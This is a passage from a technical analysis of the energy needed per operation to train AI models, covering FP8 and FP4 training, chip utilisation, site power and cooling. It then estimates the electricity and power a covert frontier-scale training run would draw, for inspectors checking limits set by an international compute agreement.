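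The shortfall comes from lower utilisation, the share of a chip's peak rate that goes into operations the model requires. Utilisation fell from 54% in BF16 to 39.5% in FP8, so doubling the peak rate made training only 1.46 times as fast (2 × 39.5 ÷ 54). If FP8 halved the time for the main multiplications and left everything else unchanged, those multiplications must have taken about 63% of the time in BF16. With the same split, the run would still take 53% as long as in BF16 if the arithmetic were four times as fast, and 37% as long if it were infinitely fast.

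Part of the remaining time goes into exchanging data between chips, and part into steps that developers keep at higher precision. In NVIDIA's method for 4-bit training, most of the large multiplications use FP4, but the following stay in 16 or 32 bits:

- the calculations by which the model relates tokens to one another (attention);
- the conversion of tokens into numbers and of the final numbers back into predictions;
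- the master copy of the parameters and the running totals that guide their adjustment;
- about 15% of the layers, mostly at the end of the network.

The last item matters more on newer chips. If 15% of the operations on a Rubin run in BF16 and the rest in FP4, the BF16 operations use about 60% of the arithmetic energy, and the average peak energy roughly doubles from 0.05–0.07 pJ to 0.11–0.14 pJ. NVIDIA suggests an 8-bit format as an alternative for the sensitive layers, which would lower the average to 0.06–0.08 pJ.

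Converting numbers to a short format also takes time. The chip has to find the largest value in each group, rescale the group and round every number in it, which can require additional memory accesses.

Larger models seem to gain more from lower precision. The table shows training speedups over BF16. The H100 figures follow from Patel and Nishball's utilisation rates, and the B200 figures come from *Quartet II* (2026), which proposes a method for 4-bit training.

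| Model | Chips | Format | Speed-up on paper | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2,048 H100s | FP8 | 2 | 1.3 |
| GPT-3 175B | 128 H100s | FP8 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 405B | up to 2,304 H100s | FP8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Test model, 3.3 billion parameters | B200 | NVFP4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Test model, 11 billion parameters | B200 | NVFP4 | 4 | 1.7 |

Larger models multiply larger matrices, so they probably spend a larger share of their time on work that low-precision formats speed up. At the lower end, *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports a speed gain of only about 20% from NVFP4 for a model with four billion parameters. At constant power, speed-ups of 1.2 to 1.7 times save about 17% to 40% of the energy.

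Scientific computing shows a similar pattern. *Characterizing GPU Energy Usage in Exascale-Ready Portable Science Applications* (Godoy, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) reports that switching some or all of the arithmetic in two physics programs from 64 to 32 bits saved 6% to 25% of the energy in one program and 45% in the other. The ideal saving would be 50%.

### Training large models in FP8 and FP4

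FP8 training has been practical for several years. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) reported that FP8 matched 16-bit training on a range of image and language models, except one small image model. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 in 2024, and by 2025 NVIDIA described FP8 training as widely adopted. For a model of DeepSeek-V3's design, FP8 saves about 16 gigabytes of memory per chip and speeds up the exchange of parameters between chips, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026).

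FP4 is harder to use because it has so few values. NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, gives every 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, which raises the storage to 4.5 bits per number. If the largest number in a group is 0.12, the scale factor is 0.02, which turns 0.12 into 6, the highest value FP4 can hold. Another number in the group, 0.09, becomes 4.5, which FP4 cannot represent. It is rounded to 4, the nearest value, which scales back to 0.08, an error of 11%.

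Such errors do little harm if they average out, but always rounding to the nearest value can push the training in one direction. NVIDIA therefore uses random rounding for the gradients, the numbers the training program uses to adjust each parameter. For example, 4.5 becomes 4 three-quarters of the time and 6 the rest, so the average is correct. A second technique mixes the numbers within a group before rounding, so that one very large number doesn't cause all the others to be rounded towards zero.

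Researchers judge the result by the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. The table compares the main published runs. The operation counts come from the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Format | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Operations | Loss above that of longer formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | FP8 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | not compared here |
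| NVIDIA test model, 2025 | NVFP4 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | under 1%, then just over 1.5% (against FP8) |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 2026 | NVFP4 | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | under 0.4% on average (against BF16) |

NVIDIA's test model showed that 4-bit training could stay stable over trillions of tokens, although the gap between it and the same model trained in FP8 widened towards the end of the run. The 4-bit model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the FP8 model. Its average on two coding tests was about three points lower, a difference NVIDIA suspected was noise.

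Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters in total, is much closer to a frontier model. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (June 2026), NVIDIA called it the largest successful demonstration of NVFP4 training that it knew of. To measure the loss gap, the company copied the partly trained model at three points, trained each copy on another 74 billion tokens in BF16 and compared the losses. This indirect test shows how much a short stretch of BF16 recovers, but a model trained in BF16 from the start might have done better still. The run also became unstable at one point, but switching to BF16 did not fix that, so the number format was probably not the cause.

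The loss gap seems to shrink as models grow. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reported a gap below 0.6% for a model that uses 8 billion parameters per token and a larger gap for one that uses 3 billion. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined the best published techniques and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. The gap was under 1.2% for the one with 8 billion parameters and under 0.81% for the one with 30 billion, of which it uses 3 billion per token.

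They also found that some layers must stay in a longer format. With every layer in FP4, training of the 8-billion-parameter model broke down after 300 billion tokens. Methods that looked better early often turned out worse, and the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. Developing a new 4-bit method therefore takes long and expensive experiments. But NVIDIA has published its recipe and software, so others can train in FP4 without repeating that work.

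So a run well above the lowest proposed ceiling, 10²⁴ FLOP, is already possible in 4-bit arithmetic. There is less evidence for larger runs. NVIDIA wrote in 2025 that a frontier model takes tens to hundreds of times 10²⁴ operations, and a run at the highest proposed ceiling, 10²⁷, would be 150 times as large as Nemotron 3 Ultra's. Developers of the largest closed models rarely disclose their number formats, so larger runs in FP8 or FP4 may exist.

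DeepSeek has introduced FP4 more cautiously. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company used it for some of the model's parameters in a training stage after the main run on text. This saves memory, but current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers.

Kimpson and colleagues consider it highly likely that someone secretly training a frontier model would use 16-bit arithmetic, because 8-bit integers are not workable. This is reasonable for the A100, which has no FP8. On later chips with FP8, an inspector who assumed 16-bit arithmetic could badly underestimate how many operations were performed with a given amount of electricity.

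### The cost of lost quality

If a shorter format makes a model slightly worse, the developer can compensate with more training. The total energy then depends on two factors:

energy to reach a given ability = energy per operation × operations needed

NVIDIA measured this trade-off for two 4-bit formats. An 8-billion-parameter model trained in MXFP4, an older format with cruder scale factors, had a loss about 2.5% higher than with BF16, compared with 1.5% higher for NVFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss. Both formats run at the same speed on Blackwell chips, so the MXFP4 model would also need about 36% more energy.

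Roughly, if closing each percentage point of the loss gap takes 36% more tokens, closing NVFP4's remaining gap of 1.5% would take about 59% more. The measured speed-up for models of that size is about 1.6 times, so the extra training would use up nearly all of the saving. For a gap of 0.4%, as in Nemotron 3 Ultra, the same rule gives 13% more tokens, which would leave most of the saving. The 13% figure is probably too low for such a long run, because each further token lowers the loss by less as training goes on.

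Finishing the run in a longer format is usually a less energy-intensive remedy. When NVIDIA switched a copy of Nemotron 3 Ultra to BF16 after 16 trillion tokens, late in the run, the gap between the two formats nearly vanished over the next 74 billion tokens. The plan for *Dory1.0-4B* was to use NVFP4 for the first 4.5 trillion tokens and BF16 for the last 1.5 trillion. With a 20% speed-up in the NVFP4 stage, that schedule saves about 13% of the time and roughly the same share of the energy.

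The damage from 4-bit precision may also be smaller than the loss suggests. On most of NVIDIA's tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, the 4-bit, 12-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 8-bit one, so a developer might see no need to train it further.

### Counting low-precision operations

Most proposed limits are stated in FLOP without specifying a number format. Koopmanschap and Barten list the ceilings in four draft agreements this way. The 2023 US executive order counted "integer or floating-point operations" without mentioning the number of bits. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) likewise counts operations of any type. Read literally, such rules count a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

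Engineers sometimes convert operations into a common unit instead. DeepSeek, for example, states the computation needed to run its V4 models in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs". If an agreement weighted operations by their number of bits, a 4-bit operation would count as a quarter of a 16-bit one, and a developer could do four times as many under the same ceiling. The training results suggest that a 4-bit operation contributes nearly as much to a model's ability as a 16-bit one, so the developer could train a much more capable model without breaking the rule.

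Scher and colleagues' rule takes the higher of the actual operation count and the 16-bit equivalent. A 4-bit operation therefore still counts as one full operation, while a 32-bit operation would presumably count as more than one. A plain count is simpler and treats 4-bit operations the same way.

Under either rule, the electricity needed for a run at the limit depends on the number format. At peak efficiency, switching from BF16 to FP4 on Rubin chips would cut it nearly ninefold but leave the run just as close to the limit. An inspector who estimates training operations from electricity use therefore has to assume the most efficient format the operator could plausibly have used.

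Limits on computing speed have a similar weakness if they are measured at 16-bit rates. Three Rubins count as about 12 H100-equivalents and have 864 gigabytes of memory, so they would stay within both of Scher and colleagues' limits for undeclared clusters. Running entirely in FP4 at half their peak rate, they could do 10²⁴ operations in about seven months. With 15% of the operations in BF16, the same work would take about 16 months, which is still less than the two years that Scher and colleagues calculated for 16 H100s.

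## From the chip's rating to the electricity meter

Peak energy per FLOP leaves out the time that chips spend waiting and the electricity that the rest of the site uses. Delivered energy per FLOP includes both. It is all the electricity a site uses, divided by the operations the model's training mathematically requires:

delivered energy per FLOP = (power per chip × PUE) ÷ (peak rate × utilisation)

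Power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the rest of the server and the network. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the site's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment, so at a PUE of 1.2, cooling and electrical losses add 20% to the equipment's consumption. Utilisation counts only the operations that the model requires. Developers often save memory by having the chips discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which uses electricity but doesn't count towards utilisation.

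### A fivefold gap on the H100

Patel and Nishball's estimate of 3.63 joules per token for GPT-3 in BF16 covers the whole site. With 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 needs about 1.05 × 10¹² operations per token. The site therefore uses about 3.5 pJ per operation, five times the chip's 0.71 pJ at peak throughput. Their estimate for Meta's Llama 3 405B, 8.8 joules per token, works out to 3.6 pJ per operation.

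At 54% utilisation, an H100 does 534 trillion useful operations per second, so 3.5 pJ corresponds to about 1,850 watts per chip at the meter. NVIDIA rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. With that rating, the gap splits into three parts of similar size:

| Cause | Factor |
|---|---|
| Chips do useful work at 54% of their peak rate | 1.85 |
| Processors, memory, fans and other server parts (1,275 watts per chip instead of 700) | 1.82 |
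| Network, storage, cooling and electrical losses (the remainder) | 1.45 |
| All three multiplied | 4.9 |

The second factor is probably too high, because servers rarely draw their full rating.

### What servers draw in practice

Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, measured the power draw of a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The server drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts while training a language model with 13 billion parameters. A stress test that loaded the AI chips, CPUs and memory at once peaked at 8.48 kilowatts, 17% below the server's rating. The idle server drew 1.86 kilowatts.

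In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025), Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues combined these readings with data from a cloud company and found that even the heaviest jobs averaged no more than 76% of the rating. Training GPT-3 on 64 servers drew 7.67 kilowatts per server, or about 960 watts per chip, including a share of the network between the servers. Estimates that assumed the full rating were wrong by 27% to 37%.

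The unused margin is mostly in the rest of the server. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) ran a stress test on H100s and recorded an average peak of 696 watts per chip, almost exactly the 700-watt rating. Eight such chips would account for about 5.6 of the 8.48 kilowatts at Brookhaven. That would leave about 2.9 kilowatts for the server's other components, compared with the 4.6 kilowatts that the server's rating allows for them.

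At 960 watts per chip and 54% utilisation, the delivered energy would be 1.8 pJ per operation before cooling and 2.0 pJ with a PUE of 1.1. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) gives a planning figure of 108,000 H100s for a 150-megawatt Meta site, which allows 1,390 watts per chip in total, or 2.6 pJ per operation. A reasonable range for large 16-bit runs on H100s is therefore 2 to 3.5 pJ, with Patel and Nishball's estimate at the top.

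Parshall's figure of about 2 pJ rests on different assumptions from this range, though it appears to match the low end. He allows 1,600 watts per H100, and his run time implies that each chip does about 790 trillion useful operations per second. That is 80% of the 16-bit peak, a share no published run comes near, but only 40% of the FP8 peak. His figure therefore fits a run in FP8.

A server that draws less power can use more energy if it takes longer to finish. Latif and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice, changing only the number of images the server processed between updates to the model. With 512 images, the server drew 4.68 kilowatts, took more than 26 hours and used 123 kilowatt-hours. With 4,096 images, it drew 6.26 kilowatts but finished in about 5 hours and used 30 kilowatt-hours. The AI chips were busy 36% of the time in the first run and 77% in the second, and while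 they were idle, they and the rest of the server kept drawing power.

### Cooling

Large modern sites have a PUE of about 1.1. For each main switchboard at its 150-megawatt site, Meta budgeted 2.7 megawatts for computing equipment and 0.3 for cooling and other mechanical systems, which implies a PUE of 1.11. On hot days, cooling briefly needed more power than budgeted. Parshall estimates that at small sites cooling adds 30% to 110% to the computing load, for a PUE of 1.3 to 2.1. At a PUE of 2.1, the same work on the same chips would take nearly twice as much electricity as at Meta's site.

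Liquid cooling reduces the total in two ways. Water carries heat away much better than air, so the servers need fewer, slower fans. The water can also be warm when it reaches the chips. NVIDIA's Rubin racks accept coolant at 45 °C, which is hotter than outdoor air almost everywhere, so a site can usually shed the heat without running chillers.

PUE captures only the second saving because, as Newkirk and colleagues point out, a meter on the server's power supply counts the server's fans as computing equipment. Suppose an air-cooled server draws 10 kilowatts, including 1.5 for fans, and the building adds 3 kilowatts. The total is 13 kilowatts and the PUE is 1.30. If liquid cooling removed the fans and the building's 3 kilowatts stayed the same, the total would fall to 11.5 kilowatts but the PUE would rise to 1.35.

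Benchmarks have the opposite bias. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024) describes the industry's standard method for measuring the power of AI systems. The method includes the power used by fans in air-cooled servers but not by the cooling that a building provides for liquid-cooled ones, because operators cannot easily tell how much of that cooling served a particular job. Comparing total electricity use avoids both problems.

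A small site may not get the full benefit of newer chips. Parshall estimates that 16 H100s in an ordinary building need about 26 kilowatts at the meter, and that an air-cooled server with eight B200s, which has slightly more computing capacity, needs about 18. The most efficient Blackwell systems would use even less power for the same computing, but they need specialised liquid-cooling equipment instead of ordinary air conditioning.

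### Better software on the same chips

During 2024, utilisation in Patel and Nishball's GPT-3 benchmark rose on the same chips from 34% to 54% in BF16 and from 29.5% to 39.5% in FP8. NVIDIA's engineers wrote faster programs for matrix multiplication and found ways to exchange data between chips that tied up fewer processing blocks. If the power per chip stayed the same, the delivered energy in BF16 fell by 37%, from 5.5 to 3.5 pJ. Moving from the H100 to the B200 cut peak energy by about the same percentage.

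Software cannot keep improving at this rate, because utilisation cannot exceed 100% and chips will always spend some time waiting. Full-scale runs also tend to fall short of benchmarks. Meta reached 41% utilisation when it trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, and 38% in a later stage with longer texts.

The share of its peak that a chip reaches also depends on the model's design. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers consist of many small networks and each token passes through only a few of them. This saves many operations, but the matrices are smaller and the chips must keep sending tokens to one another. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the training time for Llama 3 405B and less than half for DeepSeek-V3. An H100 training DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 performs 368 trillion useful operations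 per second, 19% of its peak.

Adding chips to finish sooner also increases energy use. In benchmark results that Tschand and colleagues analysed, using 64 times as many chips to adapt an existing language model cut the time by 93% but raised the energy 3.8-fold. These jobs were very short. A similar one in Newkirk and colleagues' data took about two minutes on 64 servers, so starting up and exchanging data probably took much of the time. A run lasting months would spend a far smaller share of its time starting up.

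To convert a meter reading into operations, an inspector therefore needs to know about the operator's software and model as well as the chips. Utilisation in the H100 runs above ranges from 19% to 54%, and this difference alone changes the conversion by a factor of nearly three.

### Blackwell at site scale

Meta's 150-megawatt site holds 83,000 GB200 chips, or about 1,810 watts of site power per chip. Each chip could draw up to 1,200 watts, but Meta planned for a limit of 960 and later raised it to 1,020. Its simulations suggested that lowering the limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would slow a chip by only 5% while cutting its power by 17%, so each operation would take about 12% less energy. A site with a fixed supply of electricity can therefore get more training done by running more chips at a lower limit.

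Ardestani and colleagues projected that a GB200 limited to 960 watts would train models 2.4 times as fast as an H100, and that the site would do 1.9 times as much work as it would with H100s. On the datasheet, the GB200 is only about 1.5 times as efficient as the H100. The lower power limit explains most of the difference.

A chip's actual power draw comes close to its rated limit when the work suits the chip. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) recorded the power of B200s and B300s during training. With a large image transformer, which has the same broad design as today's language models, the B200 drew 93% of its rated power and the B300 drew 92%.

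The next table combines these power figures with published training speeds. The GPT-3 rows use Patel and Nishball's estimates. For DeepSeek-V3, the speeds come from NVIDIA's benchmarks and the power figures come from Meta's plans.

| Model and chip | Format | Watts per chip at the meter | Utilisation | Delivered energy (pJ) | Peak energy (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 on H100s | BF16 | 1,850 | 54% | 3.5 | 0.71 |
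| GPT-3 on H100s | FP8 | 1,830 | 39.5% | 2.3 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 on H100s | FP8 | 1,390 | 19% | 3.8 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 on GB200s | FP8 | 1,810 | 21% | 1.7 | 0.24 |

The DeepSeek-V3 rows are rough, since NVIDIA may have run its chips at a higher power limit than Meta did. Still, they suggest the GB200 cut delivered energy by a factor of 2.2, more than the datasheet implies. Besides the power limit, a likely reason is that a GB200 rack links 72 chips directly, while an H100 server links eight. Links between servers are about ten times slower than links within them, which matters because a mixture-of-experts model sends a lot of data between chips.

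In NVIDIA's benchmark, the GB300 trains DeepSeek-V3 18% faster than the GB200. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) puts the power of a full GB300 rack at 135 kilowatts, against 120 for the GB200, an increase of 12.5%. On these figures, the GB300 would use only about 4% less energy per operation.

### NVIDIA's plan for Rubin

For Rubin, the best available figures come from NVIDIA's plan for 40,000 chips in 100 megawatts, or 2,500 watts each. The plan lists the site's combined peak rates. Dividing the power by those rates gives the energy per operation with servers, network and cooling included, but at 100% utilisation:

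| Format | Site's peak rate (FLOP/s) | Energy at peak (pJ) |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.63 |
| FP8 | 7 × 10²⁰ | 0.14 |
| NVFP4 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 0.07 |

These figures are optimistic even as peak values, because the plan relies on MaxLPS, NVIDIA's software for shifting power between chips and racks from moment to moment. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* says the software allows up to 40% more chips to run on the same power supply. Without the extra chips, the site would hold about 28,600, at 3,500 watts each, and the three figures would rise to 0.88, 0.20 and 0.10 pJ.

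Estimates of the rack's power support the same conclusion. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode*, from November 2026, notes that no official figure exists and uses 220 kilowatts for a rack of 72 chips at the high-speed setting, or about 3,060 watts per chip. At the lower setting, the figure would be roughly 2,550 watts, which is already more than NVIDIA's 2,500 before adding cooling and the network between racks. The plan therefore seems to depend on chips drawing less than their limit much of the time.

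NVIDIA projects that a very large mixture-of-experts model would need a quarter as many Rubins as GB200s. At 2,500 watts per Rubin and 1,810 per GB200, the Rubins would use about 35% as much electricity. Applying that ratio to the 1.7 pJ for DeepSeek-V3 on GB200s gives a rough estimate of 0.6 pJ for Rubin's delivered energy. Dividing the site's FP8 figure of 0.14 pJ by the GB200's utilisation of 21% gives nearly the same result, 0.7 pJ. Both calculations depend on NVIDIA's projections, and the figure from a metered training run could be quite different.

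### When a newer chip saves no energy

For *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025), Huber, Kieckhefen and colleagues trained the weather-forecasting model FourCastNet on A100s and H100s. Their energy total included the AI chips, processors and memory, but not cooling or the network.

| Chips | Hours on A100s | Hours on H100s | Kilowatt-hours on A100s | Kilowatt-hours on H100s |
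|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 139.9 | 105.3 | 120.7 | 115.6 |
| 16 | 43.3 | 32.3 | 144.9 | 145.3 |
| 32 | 28.4 | 20.7 | 175.7 | 174.3 |

According to the datasheets, the H100s should have used about 45% less energy than the A100s. With four chips, they finished 25% sooner but used only 4% less energy, because the average power per chip, including its share of the processors' power, rose from 216 to 274 watts. Even the 4% is doubtful, because the researchers could not measure the energy used by the servers' memory on the H100 system, and memory took up to 4% of the energy on the A100s.

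Both averages are far below the chips' ratings of 400 and 700 watts, which suggests that the chips spent much of their time waiting. The run on the newer chip took 25% less time. If arithmetic sped up 3.2-fold, as the chips' peak rates imply, and everything else took as long as before, then arithmetic took up only about 36% of the A100 run. Huber and colleagues suspect that loading data was a major factor. FourCastNet's weather maps are so large that each chip handled only one to four at a time.

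A faster chip does the arithmetic in less time, but it doesn't shorten the wait for storage, other processors or the network, and it draws power while it waits. A new chip therefore saves less energy on jobs that spend a larger share of their time waiting. If it also draws more power while waiting than the old chip did, it can save no energy or even use more.

Immature software can have the same effect. Zand and colleagues found that on ResNet-50, an older image model, the B200 processed 17.3 images per joule and the newer B300 only 7.6. The B300 drew barely half its rated power, so it was idle much of the time. They could not tell whether the cause was the delay in launching many small calculations or NVIDIA's unfinished software for the new chip. On the large transformer, the B300 was 11% more efficient than the B200.

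Small models can also leave a large chip partly unused. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) compared the energy B200s and H100s used to answer users' requests at the same response speed. The B200s used less in 79% to 88% of the comparisons, but the H100s generally used less when the model fitted comfortably on a single H100.

Training a frontier language model has little in common with these exceptions. Text takes up far less space than weather maps, the matrices are large, and the high cost of the chips gives developers a strong incentive to tune the software. The H100s and GB200s training DeepSeek-V3 also spent much of their time waiting, but the GB200s cut the time spent waiting as well as the time spent on arithmetic, so the gain showed up in electricity use. An operator who connected new chips through a slow network, or ran them before their software had matured, would save less energy.

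## The electricity and power draw of a covert frontier run

Two formulas turn the delivered energy per FLOP, which counts everything a site uses, into the electricity use of a whole training run:

total energy = training compute × delivered energy per FLOP

average power = total energy ÷ duration

The operator of a covert run chooses its duration, chips and number format. The chips and number format determine much of the energy used per FLOP. The agreement sets the smallest amount of compute that counts as a violation.

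### A run of 10²⁶ FLOP

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is a good worked example because it was recently at the frontier of AI training. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than this much compute, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

Suppose the operator uses H100s in BF16 for 100 days, at 3.5 picojoules (pJ) per operation.

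1. **Energy.** 10²⁶ operations at 3.5 × 10⁻¹² joules each take 3.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, or about 97 gigawatt-hours. About 9,300 American households use that much in a year.
2. **Power.** A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the average power is about 40 megawatts.
3. **Chips.** At 1,850 watts per chip, including its share of the site, the run needs about 22,000 H100s.

For Rubin, NVIDIA's site plan implies 0.14 pJ per FP8 operation at peak rates. At 40% utilisation, about what H100s reached with GPT-3 in FP8, the energy per operation rises to 0.36 pJ. The same run then takes about 10 gigawatt-hours, or 4 megawatts for 100 days, on about 1,650 chips in 23 racks.

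In NVFP4 at 30% utilisation, the run would use about 7 gigawatt-hours and draw about 3 megawatts on 1,100 chips. The 30% is a guess. If 15% of the operations stay in BF16, as in NVIDIA's published method, a Rubin can reach at most 46% of its NVFP4 peak even if it never waits for data, so 30% would be about two-thirds of that maximum.

### Runs from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP

The table below sets out the assumptions for each chip.

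| Chip and format | Watts per chip at the meter | Utilisation | Delivered energy (pJ) | Plausible range (pJ) | Energy for 10²⁶ FLOP (gigawatt-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, BF16 | 1,060 | 54% | 6.3 | 3.6 to 6.3 | 175 |
| H100, BF16 | 1,850 | 54% | 3.5 | 2.0 to 3.5 | 97 |
| H100, FP8 | 1,830 | 39.5% | 2.3 | 1.8 to 3.8 | 64 |
| GB200, FP8 | 1,810 | 40% | 0.9 | 0.9 to 1.7 | 25 |
| Rubin, FP8 | 2,500 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.36 to 0.95 | 10 |
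| Rubin, NVFP4 | 2,500 | 30% | 0.24 | 0.24 to 0.67 | 7 |

The A100 row assumes that A100 sites lose as much between the chip's rating and the meter as H100 sites do. For the GB200 and the H100 in FP8, the upper end of the range is the estimate for DeepSeek-V3. For Rubin, the upper end assumes roughly half the utilisation and 3,500 watts per chip, which a site would need without NVIDIA's power-shifting software.

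With these central values, a run of 100 days would draw the following average power, in kilowatts (kW) or megawatts (MW):

| Chip and format | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, BF16 | 730 kW | 7.3 MW | 73 MW | 730 MW |
| H100, BF16 | 400 kW | 4.0 MW | 40 MW | 400 MW |
| H100, FP8 | 270 kW | 2.7 MW | 27 MW | 270 MW |
| GB200, FP8 | 100 kW | 1.0 MW | 10 MW | 100 MW |
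| Rubin, FP8 | 41 kW | 410 kW | 4.1 MW | 41 MW |
| Rubin, NVFP4 | 28 kW | 280 kW | 2.8 MW | 28 MW |

Over two years, the same runs would draw about a seventh as much:

| Chip and format | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, BF16 | 100 kW | 1.0 MW | 10 MW | 100 MW |
| H100, BF16 | 55 kW | 550 kW | 5.5 MW | 55 MW |
| H100, FP8 | 36 kW | 360 kW | 3.6 MW | 36 MW |
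| GB200, FP8 | 14 kW | 140 kW | 1.4 MW | 14 MW |
| Rubin, FP8 | 5.7 kW | 57 kW | 570 kW | 5.7 MW |
| Rubin, NVFP4 | 3.8 kW | 38 kW | 380 kW | 3.8 MW |

The smallest entries are the least realistic, because a handful of chips in an ordinary building would not be cooled as efficiently as a 100-megawatt site. A load of 5.7 kilowatts corresponds to two or three Rubins. NVIDIA does offer a liquid-cooled group of four, the NVL4. In FP8 at 40% utilisation, four Rubins would finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 months. They would count as 16.2 H100-equivalents, just over the limit for undeclared clusters in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement.

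The inputs differ greatly in how much they matter:

| Input | Range | Effect on energy | Effect on average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the run | 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,000-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Chip and format | H100 in BF16 to Rubin in FP8 | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| Duration | 100 days to two years | none | 7.3-fold |
| Utilisation in a given format | 21% to 40% | 1.9-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Cooling and electrical losses (PUE) | 1.1 to 2.1 | 1.9-fold | 1.9-fold |
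| Power-shifting software on Rubin | with or without | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |

If an inspector knows the ceiling but not the chip, format or duration, the possible power draw of a run at the ceiling therefore spans a factor of about 70. Knowing which chips a suspect could have obtained would narrow this range much more than better estimates of utilisation or cooling, which would help only slightly.

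### Where the tenfold saving comes from

Moving from H100s in BF16 to Rubins in FP8 cuts the energy about tenfold, and moving to Rubins in NVFP4 cuts it about fifteenfold. Four factors multiply to give those totals:

| Factor | Rubin in FP8 | Rubin in NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Better hardware at a constant 16 bits | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Shorter numbers, at peak rates | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| Lower utilisation | 0.74 | 0.56 |
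| Less power for the rest of the site, relative to the chip | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| All four multiplied | about 10 | about 15 |

Shorter number formats save the most energy, even after lower utilisation reduces their factor to 3.2 in FP8 and 4.9 in NVFP4. The hardware factor assumes that each Rubin is rated at 1,800 watts. At 2,300 watts, the hardware factor would fall to 1.2 and the site factor would rise to 2.4, leaving the total unchanged.

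The site factor is the least well supported of the four because it compares a high estimate for H100 sites with NVIDIA's plan for Rubin. Using Meta's planning figure of 1,390 watts per H100 would lower the factor to 1.4, and it would be close to 1 if the Rubin site also did not use the power-shifting software. Epoch AI assumes that an AI site needs 2.5 times the rated power of its chips. A Rubin site would then need 4,500 watts per chip, far more than the 2,500 in NVIDIA's plan. Sites usually draw less than their capacity, but even at three-quarters of capacity, the Rubin site would draw about 3,400 watts per chip.

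The tenfold saving is near the top of what the evidence supports, because the central value for the H100 in BF16 is at the high end of its range and the one for Rubin is at the low end. The saving is fourfold if the H100 uses 2.0 pJ and a Rubin running at 40% utilisation without the software uses 0.5 pJ.

Part of Rubin's advantage in this comparison also comes from a change of number format that an H100 owner could make too. An operator already training in FP8 on H100s would cut its energy per operation about sixfold by moving to Rubins and staying in FP8. The rough estimates for DeepSeek-V3, 3.8 pJ on H100s and 0.6 to 0.7 pJ on Rubins, give nearly the same ratio.

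### Checking the method

The table can be checked against Parshall's run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which draws 32 megawatts for two years. For the same run on H100s in FP8, the table gives 36 megawatts, about an eighth more, because it assumes 1,830 watts per chip at the meter, while Parshall assumes 1,600. In BF16 the run would draw about 55 megawatts.

On Rubins in FP8, the run would need about 2,200 chips and 5.6 megawatts. Parshall regards sites above about 10 megawatts as easy to detect by satellite, so switching chips would take the run from well above that level to below it.

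Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. At 3.5 pJ per operation, the run would take 37 gigawatt-hours. Meta used about 16,000 H100s at 41% utilisation, which implies that the run lasted about 68 days. Its average power would then be 23 megawatts, close to Epoch AI's figure of 22 megawatts.

The agreement is partly luck, because two differences almost cancel. Epoch AI's figure works out at about 1,375 watts per chip, well below the 1,850 watts used to calculate the 3.5 pJ figure, and neither wattage is a meter reading. Meta's utilisation was also well below the 54% assumed in that calculation.

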